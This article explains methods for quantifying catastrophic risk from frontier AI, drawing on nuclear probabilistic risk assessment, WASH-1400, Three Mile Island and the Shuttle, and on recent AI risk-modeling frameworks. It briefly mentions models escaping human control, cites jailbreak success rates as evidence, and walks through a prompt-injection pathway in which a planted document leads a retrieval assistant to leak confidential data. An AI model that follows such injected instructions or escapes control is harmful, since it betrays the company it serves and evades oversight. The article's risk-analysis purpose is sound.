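# Probabilistic analysis or point estimates: how to quantify catastrophic risk in reports on advanced AI

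## What a risk report must express, and what "probabilistic" and "deterministic" mean

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish reports on the catastrophic risks of those models, which include biological attacks, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and models that escape human control. Several laws and voluntary commitments now call for assessments of these risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they largely leave the method undefined.

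A developer has to tell its readers how large a catastrophic risk is when no such catastrophe has happened. It can't count past AI-assisted pandemics the way an insurer counts car accidents, so any figure has to come from reasoning about how the harm could arise, tests of the model, and expert judgement. The developer also has to decide what kind of figure to give, if any. Engineers and health scientists developed methods for this problem decades ago, but the two professions use some of the same words for different things.

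### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each possible course of events gives a triplet of a scenario $s$, its likelihood $p$ and its consequence $x$. The risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

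Without likelihoods, a risk report describes only hazard, which in their usage means a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

The difference matters for AI because developers mostly measure what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability is a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. The same distinction separates capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and size of harm, for example no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths.

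A small misuse scenario, loosely adapted from one of theirs, illustrates the parts. Criminals use an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, and send them to staff at an electricity company. The initiating event, which starts a sequence that could end in harm, is an attacker's attempt. Three safeguards could stop the attack: the model may refuse to help, the company's filters and staff may catch the email, and the barrier between the office network and the control room may hold. Exposure is the extent to which people, systems or assets could be harmed once the sequence has started, here the homes and hospitals that the company supplies. Consequence is the harm at the end of the sequence, measured in a stated unit such as deaths during a resulting blackout.

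A diagram that follows the attempt forward through each safeguard's success or failure is an event tree. With invented numbers, suppose that attackers make 50 attempts a year, that the model helps in one of every five, that one in ten of the resulting emails gets through, and that one in fifty of those intrusions reaches the control room. (To keep the tree small, an attacker whom the model refuses gives up.) Then

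$$50 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{50} = 0.02 \text{ blackouts a year,}$$

or one every fifty years. If each blackout cuts off a million people and 20 of them die, the triplet for this scenario is complete.

Each fraction in the chain depends on the steps before it. Attackers who can get round a model's refusals are probably also better than average at fooling office staff, so the one-in-ten figure has to be for those attackers, not attackers in general. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, states that the probability of A and B together is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Analysts who use the probability of B alone can badly understate a risk.

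A fault tree works backwards from the blackout to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It may reveal routes that the event tree misses, such as an unprotected remote-access device that lets an attacker in without phishing.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from access to an AI system. In the same example, an attacker with the model's help causes a blackout one time in 500. If the attacker could get only one email in 200 past the company without the model, the chance would be one in 10,000. The uplift is the difference between these two probabilities.

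Multiplying once more would give 0.4 deaths a year, but a fault that killed two people every five years would give the same product, and few people would regard the two as the same risk. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick rejected "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk and preferred a risk curve. To draw one, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and, for each level of harm, adds up the likelihoods of all the scenarios at least that bad. The curve then gives the chance of ten deaths or more, a hundred or more, and so on. The curves for two designs may cross, in which case neither design is riskier at every level of harm.

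Critics of early reactor studies objected that no finite list of scenarios can cover everything that might happen, so the scenario to worry about is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an entry, number N+1, for everything not otherwise on the list. They gave this entry its own probability, based on the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. This reply is useful because it turns a vague worry into an estimate that people can argue about, but how much it helps depends on the length of the record. Decades of reactor operation without a surprise provide some evidence, but a month without one after the release of a new model provides very little.

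### Frequency, belief and two kinds of uncertainty

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "how likely". They call the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, a frequency, and a degree of belief a probability. To define a scale for belief, they imagined a blindfolded draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is defined as the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has that same confidence, even though the race takes place only once.

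On this view, a person can give a probability to something that has never occurred. Kaplan and Garrick also saw a shortage of data, a common objection to using probabilities, as a reason to use them. In that situation, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

They also claimed that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. But *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2000) describes an exercise of 1988–1990 in which 11 European teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility and produced widely varying estimates of its risk. One team's number therefore partly reflects who was on the team, though this does not refute the idea of probability as belief. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements, is meant to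 limit this effect. The organisers train experts to match their stated confidence to how often they turn out to be right, and they consult people of different backgrounds. In one common version, the Delphi method, the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again.

A statement about risk can also combine frequency and belief. In the phishing example, the frequency of blackouts is given as 0.02 a year. Nobody knows its true value, but a developer might be 90% confident that it is below 0.1. Kaplan and Garrick called such a statement a "probability of frequency" and thought it the right form for most serious risk estimates.

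The doubt in such a statement has two sources, variability and lack of knowledge. Variability means real differences between cases, which more study can describe but cannot remove, whereas study can reduce lack of knowledge. Engineers often call the two aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Paté-Cornell explains them with a die. The next throw of a fair die is uncertain even though each face has a known chance of one in six. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are uncertain too. Health scientists more often think about populations. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of a 2009 report on risk assessment by the US National Research Council, uses pesticides as an example. People near a sprayed field receive different doses because they differ in age, diet and habits, and nobody knows exactly how much of the chemical reaches them.

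Mixing the two can hide what a number means. For example, a figure of one phishing email in ten getting through could mean that every company stops nine emails out of ten, or that nine companies in ten stop every email and the tenth stops none. In both cases, a single email to a randomly chosen company has a 10% chance of success. After ten emails to the same company, the chance of at least one success is about 65% in the first case (if the attempts are independent) but still 10% in the second. The remedy also differs, because the second case requires finding the companies that stop nothing.

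Lack of knowledge, by contrast, can make the estimate wrong for every company at once, for example if a developer has misjudged how easily attackers can get round its model's refusals. Touzet and colleagues think lack of knowledge accounts for most of the uncertainty about advanced AI, because incident data are scarce and developers, who train their models rather than design them piece by piece, cannot fully explain how they behave.

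### The two meanings of "deterministic"

In health and environmental assessment, a deterministic calculation takes a single value for each input and gives a single result. The National Academies define a deterministic model as one that "provides a single solution for the stated variables" and add that it does not explicitly simulate the effects of uncertainty or variability. The result is a point estimate, which is a single number for a risk, or for one of its inputs, given without a distribution.

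In engineering, deterministic safety analysis is a pass-or-fail test. The analyst picks a severe scenario in advance, assumes bad conditions, and checks whether the system stays within a fixed limit. The result does not include a probability. Touzet and colleagues give an example from aviation, where a manufacturer must show that an aircraft can still climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The aircraft has to pass however rarely engines fail at that moment. An AI developer could run a similar test by giving skilled testers two weeks to extract working phishing tools from a model and counting a single success as a fail.

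People who argue about "deterministic methods" often confuse these meanings. A health scientist would call the phishing calculation deterministic because it uses one value per input to arrive at 0.02 blackouts a year, while an engineer would call it probabilistic because it multiplies likelihoods along a sequence of failures. The criticism that deterministic assessment ignores uncertainty fits a calculation with single best guesses much better than it fits the aircraft test, which deals with uncertainty by assuming the worst and leaving a safety margin.

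"Probabilistic" also has two meanings. Engineers associate it with event trees, fault trees and long lists of accident sequences, while health scientists use it to mean putting distributions into a formula in place of single values. The National Academies chapter avoids the phrase "probabilistic risk assessment" because of its association with fault trees, and uses "quantitative uncertainty analysis" instead. Both practices estimate the likelihood and size of harm across many scenarios and carry the uncertainty through to the result, which is the core of probabilistic analysis in the broad sense.

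Assessments can also be quantitative or qualitative, depending only on whether their results are numbers or words. The aircraft test uses many numbers but no probabilities, and a word such as "unlikely" can express a probability without a number. Semi-quantitative methods assign scores to verbal categories, as the British government does when it plots national emergencies on a grid of likelihood and impact. A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can draw on numbers, words or both.

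Paté-Cornell argues that purely verbal analysis does not let a decision-maker compare risks rationally and generally neglects the dependencies between events. Touzet and colleagues also favour numbers, but they warn that people give figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones, even when they have little basis.

### Six levels of treating uncertainty

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sorts the ways of handling uncertainty into six levels, from 0 to 5. The middle column below follows the summary by Touzet and colleagues and uses Abrahamsson's short names for levels 1 and 2. The right-hand column continues the phishing example with invented figures.

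| Level | What the analyst provides | Phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | Attackers could use the model to help cause a blackout |
| 1 | The worst case: the greatest possible damage to the whole population | The national grid fails in midwinter and 50,000 people die |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound: the greatest damage to the groups most likely to suffer it | One company's customers lose power for a week and 200 die |
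| 3 | A best estimate: a mean, median or mode | 0.02 blackouts a year, with 20 deaths in each |
| 4 | A single risk curve | Each year, a 2% chance of at least 10 deaths and a 0.1% chance of at least 1,000 |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The chance of at least 10 deaths is 2% on the central curve, 0.2% on the lowest and 15% on the highest |

Point estimates belong at level 3 when they are best guesses and at level 2 when they are deliberately cautious. Multiplying several cautious inputs together overstates the result, a problem called compounded conservatism. If the analyst triples each of the four inputs in the phishing calculation to be cautious, the result rises 81-fold, from one blackout in fifty years to more than three every two years. Pass-or-fail tests have no level of their own, but they come closest to levels 1 and 2, because they also fix a severe case without giving its probability.

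Full distributions begin at level 4. They are usually produced by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times until the results form a distribution. The single curve at level 4 blends variability with lack of knowledge, so a reader cannot tell which of them explains a wide spread. At level 5, the analyst separates the two by drawing one possible state of the facts, running the whole simulation under it to get a curve, and then repeating the process for other possible states. Curves that lie close together indicate that the experts or data sources largely agree, but if the curves lie far apart, the central one deserves little confidence. Kaplan and Garrick had already concluded in 1981 that even a whole curve was not enough to express risk and that a family of curves was needed.

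Touzet and colleagues present the levels as steps in reducing uncertainty, and urge analysts to aim for the higher ones when decisions about AI carry high stakes. "Reducing" seems the wrong word for the highest level, where analysts draw a family of curves. The curves show uncertainty that a single number would hide, but drawing them adds no new knowledge about attackers or power grids. Showing that uncertainty can be very useful, but it takes a lot of work, and Paté-Cornell herself treated when a full analysis is justified as an open question.

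There are four positions on what developers should publish. Advocates of probabilistic analysis want a distribution of harm across many scenarios, at level 4 or 5. A second group prefers a cautious point estimate based on pessimistic inputs, or a pass-or-fail test against a fixed limit. A third thinks the present evidence can support no more than a verbal rating such as "low", with the argument for it set out in full. The fourth would give a range or an upper bound for the probability, without choosing a single value within it.

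## The case for probabilistic analysis, from nuclear and space engineering

Engineers have estimated full distributions of harm mostly for nuclear reactors. Uranium fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the core, which contains the fuel, melts. The analysis is manageable because a large release of radioactivity nearly always has to start with a melted core. Engineers can look for all the ways a core could melt and then work out what would happen next.

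### A reactor analysis, step by step

The analysts first list the initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how many times a year each one happens. For each initiating event they draw an event tree, and they use fault trees to find the probability that each safety system in it fails. They multiply along every branch to get the yearly frequency of each accident sequence, then add up the frequencies of the sequences that end with a damaged core to get the core damage frequency.

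The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this part of the work Level 1. In Level 2, analysts start from the damaged cores and estimate how often radioactive material escapes from the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and how much gets out. In Level 3, they use data on the weather and the nearby population to estimate deaths, illnesses and contaminated land. Each level uses the results of the one before, so a mistake in Level 1 affects Levels 2 and 3.

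To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a small pipe breaks once in every hundred years of operation, and the reactor loses cooling water. Two high-pressure pumps should replace the water. If they don't, the operators can lower the reactor's pressure and use a separate set of low-pressure pumps. The event tree has three endings: the high-pressure pumps save the core, the low-pressure pumps save it, or both systems fail and the core melts.

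To find out how often the high-pressure system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree for the outcome "no water reaches the core". Either pump can supply enough water alone, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of not starting. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.0004. However, both pumps draw water through one valve, which sticks shut with a probability of 0.0006. There is also a 0.001 chance that a mechanic has made the same mistake on both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Any of these three events would stop the water, so the analyst adds their probabilities (a close approximation when they are this small) and gets 0.002. An analyst who considered only separate pump failures would underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of five.

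Suppose also that the low-pressure pumps fail one time in ten when the high-pressure system has already failed. The table gives the resulting frequency of core damage and adds a second initiating event, a loss of grid power.

| Initiating event | Times a year | First safeguard fails | Second safeguard fails | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pipe break | 0.01 | High-pressure pumps: 0.002 | Low-pressure pumps: 0.1 | 0.000002 |
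| Loss of grid power | 0.05 | Diesel generators: 0.004 | Grid power returns too late: 0.1 | 0.00002 |

The core damage frequency is 0.000022 a year, or about once in 45,000 years. Power cuts account for nine-tenths of it, so better diesel generators would make this plant much safer, but better pumps would hardly matter.

For Level 2, suppose the containment fails after one in ten of the melts that follow a pipe break, but after one in five of those that follow a power cut, because its cooling needs electricity too. A large release then happens 0.0000042 times a year. For Level 3, suppose a large release kills 100 people if the wind is blowing towards a town, which it does a quarter of the time, and 5 people otherwise. The chance of at least 5 deaths is about 4 in a million per year, and the chance of at least 100 is about 1 in a million. These are two points on a risk curve. A real analysis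 has thousands of sequences, which the analysts combine by Monte Carlo simulation.

Several weak safeguards can together provide a fairly strong defence. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, a reactor loses its normal supply of water and has five other systems that might replace it. They fail with probabilities of 95%, 26%, 12%, 32% and 28%, but all five fail together only about 0.3% of the time. This result holds only if each percentage is the probability that a system fails given that the ones before it have failed.

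### Two decades of failed estimates

For a long time, nuclear engineers could estimate how bad an accident might be but not how likely it was. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the nuclear regulator, describes a 1957 study of worst-case accidents for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Some experts consulted for the study refused to give any probability because they thought a number would suggest that the probability could be calculated.

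From 1953, General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, tried to calculate the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of the small malfunctions that might lead to it. The company's engineers had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, its statisticians knew little about reactors, and in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not succeeded. Another contractor then estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission attributed the problem to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, and continued to rely on engineering judgement and pass-or-fail tests of reactor designs.

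The commission tried again for political reasons. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see an unpublished update of the 1957 study, in which the estimated consequences were even worse. The commission refused but promised a new study that would include probabilities. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had some reason to distrust the results before they saw them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. His team had planned to rely on fault trees, but these worked poorly for accidents in which several safety systems affect one another, so the team added event trees. They analysed two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, in detail and applied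 the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980.

The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or once in 200 years across 100 reactors. The most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. For the less likely kinds, a computer analyzed 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population. The estimated chance per reactor-year was 1 in 3 million for at least 10 early deaths, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in 100 million for at least 1,000. The team stated that these probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

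Before the study, reactor designers had worried most about a break in a large pipe. The team's estimates for Surry pointed elsewhere.

| Width of the break | Frequency per reactor-year | Core melts that follow, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 170,000 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The smallest breaks were ten times as common as the largest, and the emergency cooling for small breaks was not much more reliable than for large ones, so the smallest breaks caused about seven times as many melts. Operators also had to realign the emergency cooling partway through an accident, and human error accounted for much of the chance of failure at that stage.

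The team also used the trees to find dependencies that are easy to miss. If a certain pipe burst, fragments of a flywheel from one of the main pumps might disable the emergency cooling as well, so the team could not treat the two failures as independent. Elsewhere, two valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from emergency pipework built for about a quarter of that pressure. One valve could stick open without anyone noticing, and if the second then failed, the water would burst the pipework, disable that part of the emergency cooling and give radioactive material a way out past the containment. The team estimated the probability of this sequence at only about 1 in 250,000 per year, but it was the main contributor to the probability of the larger releases from Surry. They calculated that testing each valve monthly would reduce the sequence's probability by a factor of about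 20.

### The 1978 review

According to the study's summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 Americans in a given year. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that reactor odds, unlike poker odds, are not known exactly. After a congressman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts, including some of the study's past critics and defenders, to review it.

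Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and called the study the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated error ranges were far too narrow. The study's team had too little data for many inputs, could not properly quantify common-cause failures, and in places used the wrong statistical methods.

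The errors ran in both directions, so the reviewers could not say where the true figure lay. The treatment of common-cause failures probably made reactors look too safe. But the team gave operators no credit for improvising. At the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, operators made emergency repairs to shut the reactor down when a seven-hour fire affected more than 1,600 cables. The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the team claimed. Some hazards and faults fit poorly into trees with two-way branches, because a fire can be any size and a valve can leak instead of sticking.

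Lewis and colleagues also called the study "inscrutable", because a reader could hardly follow a calculation through it. That is a serious fault in a method whose advocates promise transparency, since publishing the working behind an estimate makes it easier to check only if readers can find the relevant part.

Even a review from the industry's side agreed that the study had understated its uncertainties. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by Science Applications, Inc., a firm that had worked on the original study, argued that the study's mean result was probably 12 times too high, which would mean reactors were safer than Rasmussen's team had thought. It also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

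In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The commission also said that it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, cooling pumps failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't work either, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained through the valve for hours. The operators misread the situation and switched off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

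The accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss of coolant made much worse by human error, and Rasmussen's team had ranked both high among the sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator paid too little attention to them in its research and rules. Rasmussen's team had also concluded that a melted core need not cause a public disaster, and in the accident the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and the public received no significant dose of radiation. These are good reasons to count the accident in the method's favour, but the team had not foreseen the sequence of events, in which operators turned off the pumps, and had studied a reactor of a different design.

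The accident gives much less support to the figure of 1 in 20,000. By 1978 the country's large commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years. If the figure were right, the chance of a core melt in that time would be about 1.5%, and at five times the rate it would still be only about 7%. A single accident can be bad luck, and analysts may disagree about whether to count a partial melt, but the accident does not suggest that the estimate was too high. Three Mile Island also makes an earlier doubt from Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, look reasonable. He had doubted in a footnote that the method could show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already established.

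### From a single study to a numerical benchmark

After the accident, the regulator and the industry paid for new work on fires, earthquakes and human error. The regulator's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants and drew on more than 15 years of new data. According to Bartel, the results resembled those of 1975 but showed the plants were somewhat safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put a draft through two peer reviews, its own and one sponsored by the American Nuclear Society. These reviews answered one of the main complaints of 1978. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, said in 2015 that the frequencies in the original study had turned out "more or less right". He attributed the remaining mistakes to missing data and experiments.

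In 1995 the regulator adopted a policy of using probabilistic analysis in all its work, as far as methods and data allow, alongside its older pass-or-fail rules. Its benchmark for judging a plant's risk is a core damage frequency of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If 100 reactors just met that benchmark, there would be about one case of core damage a century on average. Core damage is several steps short of harm to the public, and analysts can estimate it with more confidence than deaths because they don't need to know how the containment will behave or which way the wind will blow.

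Such a benchmark lets a regulator compare plants and judge a proposed change against a fixed standard. It is useful only if analysts make reasonably honest estimates and include the same kinds of accident each time. Otherwise, a plant can appear to meet the benchmark because its owner left fires out of the analysis.

### The Space Shuttle

Engineers at NASA, the American space agency, began using fault trees in the 1960s. The numbers they obtained had very large uncertainties, and they began to move away from the method at about the time that nuclear engineers adopted it. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

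In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, so the engineers were much closer.

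The two numbers alone were not enough to settle the disagreement. An event tree would have required someone to estimate, among other things, the chance that hot gas would burn through the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The engineers had already seen those seals erode and could have challenged that estimate. A manager who gives only a total doesn't have to defend any such estimate, and the total may reflect little more than confidence in the programme. An analysis can still give an absurd answer, as it did for the contractor whose reactors were supposed to outlast the universe.

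### What the method needs in order to work

Advocates of probabilistic analysis value the ranking of causes more than the final total. Engineers can use the ranking to decide what to fix, and analysts can sometimes trust it even when the total is badly wrong, because one mistaken input, such as the rate of operator error, may raise or lower many sequences together. At Surry, the ranking led to a cheap, specific remedy for the pair of valves, and Lewis and colleagues reported that the reactors with this problem had dealt with it by 1978. Close rankings call for more caution. Small breaks ranked ahead of large ones by a factor of about seven, but the team's error range for a leading large-break sequence was about a factor of ten.

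A written analysis also gives critics specific claims to dispute. In a separate report, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that reactor studies ignore damage from ageing, assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do, and treat the steel vessel around the core as fail-proof, even though brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance of a vessel rupturing at 1 in 10 million per year, and calculated that it would matter only if it were at least 100 times higher. The dispute over the vessel is therefore about whether vessels rupture more often than about once in 100,000 years of operation. Metallurgists can investigate that question, but they could not test a general claim that reactors are dangerous.

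This kind of analysis depends on breaking a reactor into parts that engineers understand. No commercial core had melted when Rasmussen's team began, but pumps, valves and pipes had failed many times in many kinds of plant. The team could use these records to estimate how likely a whole safety system was to fail, and where a system had a record of its own, the estimates matched it closely. The data have since improved. An appendix to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* gives a probability and an uncertainty distribution for each of many component faults. Anyone applying the method to a new technology, including AI, has to ask whether the technology has parts like these, with specified functions and a history of failures.

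Even for reactors, the estimates are weakest for events with few or no records. Rasmussen's team expected earthquakes, floods and tidal waves to add little to the risk. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the emergency power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. The team had studied American plants, so Fukushima doesn't refute their estimate, but it shows how much can depend on an initiating event that analysts regard as minor. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the figures because they found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. An attacker chooses when and where to strike and can look for the weakest safeguard, so records of accidental failures are little help in estimating the risk of deliberate ones.

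Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. Lewis and colleagues accepted it where the experts have long experience of the system, and pointed out that the odds on racehorses agree remarkably well with the results over many races. But people who set those odds see the outcome within minutes and set new odds the next day, and nobody has had that kind of practice estimating the probability of a core melt.

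Where data are inadequate, the reviewers recommended that engineers still draw the trees, which show how an accident could unfold even without numbers on the branches. They advised against using the method to state absolute probabilities in such cases unless the analyst gives only an upper or lower bound or carefully qualifies the result. Otherwise, they wrote, analysts should state the limits of what they know "without pressure to quantify".

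## Probabilistic models of harm from AI

Unlike a reactor, with its pumps and valves, an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Jackson and colleagues add that the engineering method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is hard for a general-purpose model because it works in open-ended settings and its errors can look like correct answers. Adapting the method therefore requires dividing up something other than the model itself. One group of researchers starts from the properties of an AI system, and another from the crimes that people could commit with its help.

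### Tracing harm from a system's properties

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, replace a reactor's components with what they call aspects. An aspect can be a capability, such as planning; an area of knowledge, such as biochemistry; or an affordance, meaning a tool, permission or other circumstance that lets the system act, such as an internet connection. Aspects also include what the system could harm, such as people's health or the power grid.

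For each aspect in turn, assessors imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and look for harms that would become possible. They consider harm from competence, when a system does something dangerous well, and from incompetence, when it does something useful badly. The two can combine. For example, a system that plans well but misses side effects may carry out a harmful plan efficiently. Assessors can also look at pairs of aspects, because detailed knowledge of computer security is more worrying in a system that has access to other people's machines.

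This search is broad but fairly shallow. Wisakanto and colleagues accept the lack of depth because they think a precise analysis of a few familiar dangers would miss the unfamiliar ones.

A risk pathway links an aspect of an AI system to a harm. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions using a library of documents, and an outsider plants a document containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves that document and follows the instructions, and confidential data leaves the company. Assessors can trace these steps forwards from the assistant's ability to take in new documents, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leaked data, as in a fault tree.

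They then estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a simplified formula:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance its new model can help an attacker disrupt a water company. If it can, there is a 2% chance that someone uses it for this within a year, and a 5% chance that such an attack kills at least 20 people. Multiplying the three gives a probability of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, that someone uses the model in such an attack within a year and kills at least 20 people.

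Tests can help assessors estimate the probability of individual steps. If testers get past a model's safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to do the same, after considering how closely the tests resemble the scenario.

Assessors then place the scenario on two scales. The first has six Harm Severity Levels, which Wisakanto and colleagues define by several kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and job losses.

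| Level | Name | Deaths | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700 or more | The 9/11 attacks |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

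Higher levels cover wider ranges of death tolls, because harm from AI might spread from one part of society to another. The deadliest event in HSL-1 kills about 20 times as many people as the least deadly, but in HSL-5 the ratio is more than 140.

The second scale gives the likelihood over a stated period, such as one year or five. LL-8 covers everything from 1 in 10 to certainty, LL-7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each band below is ten times less likely, down to LL-1 at 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. LL-0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, such as building a perpetual motion machine. No band covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. The attack on the water company would be HSL-2 and LL-5.

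### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because a precise probability for something unprecedented would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Assessors can also choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 more easily than they can defend 1 in 2,000. In the example, raising the chance of misuse from 2% to 3% would change the result to about 1 in 1,300, but the scenario would stay in LL-5. With bands, assessors also don't have to calculate an error range for every estimate.

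Without that work, readers can't tell how much the assessors know, because every scenario gets a tenfold band whether the evidence is good or poor. If the chance of misuse could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, the attack could belong in LL-4, LL-5 or LL-6, but the reader may see only "LL-5". A single band is therefore closer to a rounded point estimate than to a distribution. Assessors may give one scenario several combinations of severity and likelihood, which helps when it could unfold in different ways. But Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future research to add formal error bars for the assessors' own uncertainty.

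The results go into a report card. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the card shows the highest level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. Using the highest values prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario.

However, reporting only the highest level can understate the total risk. Twenty separate scenarios with a 1 in 2,000 chance each have a combined chance of about 1 in 100, yet the card would show the same level as for one of them. Reactor analysts avoid this problem by adding the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core. Readers of the report card can partly make up for it by consulting the tool's grid, which gives the number of scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and its log of the assessors'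 reasons and assumptions. When the paper appeared, the tool was a spreadsheet that users had only begun to test.

### Cybercrime with and without AI

Analysts of cyberattacks can start from crimes that already happen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The models follow the six steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). An analyst chooses the scenarios, breaks each one into factors, estimates the factors for a world without useful AI, picks a measure of AI ability, asks experts how the factors would change as that measure rises, and combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

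Each model has four factors:

$$\text{expected damage per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

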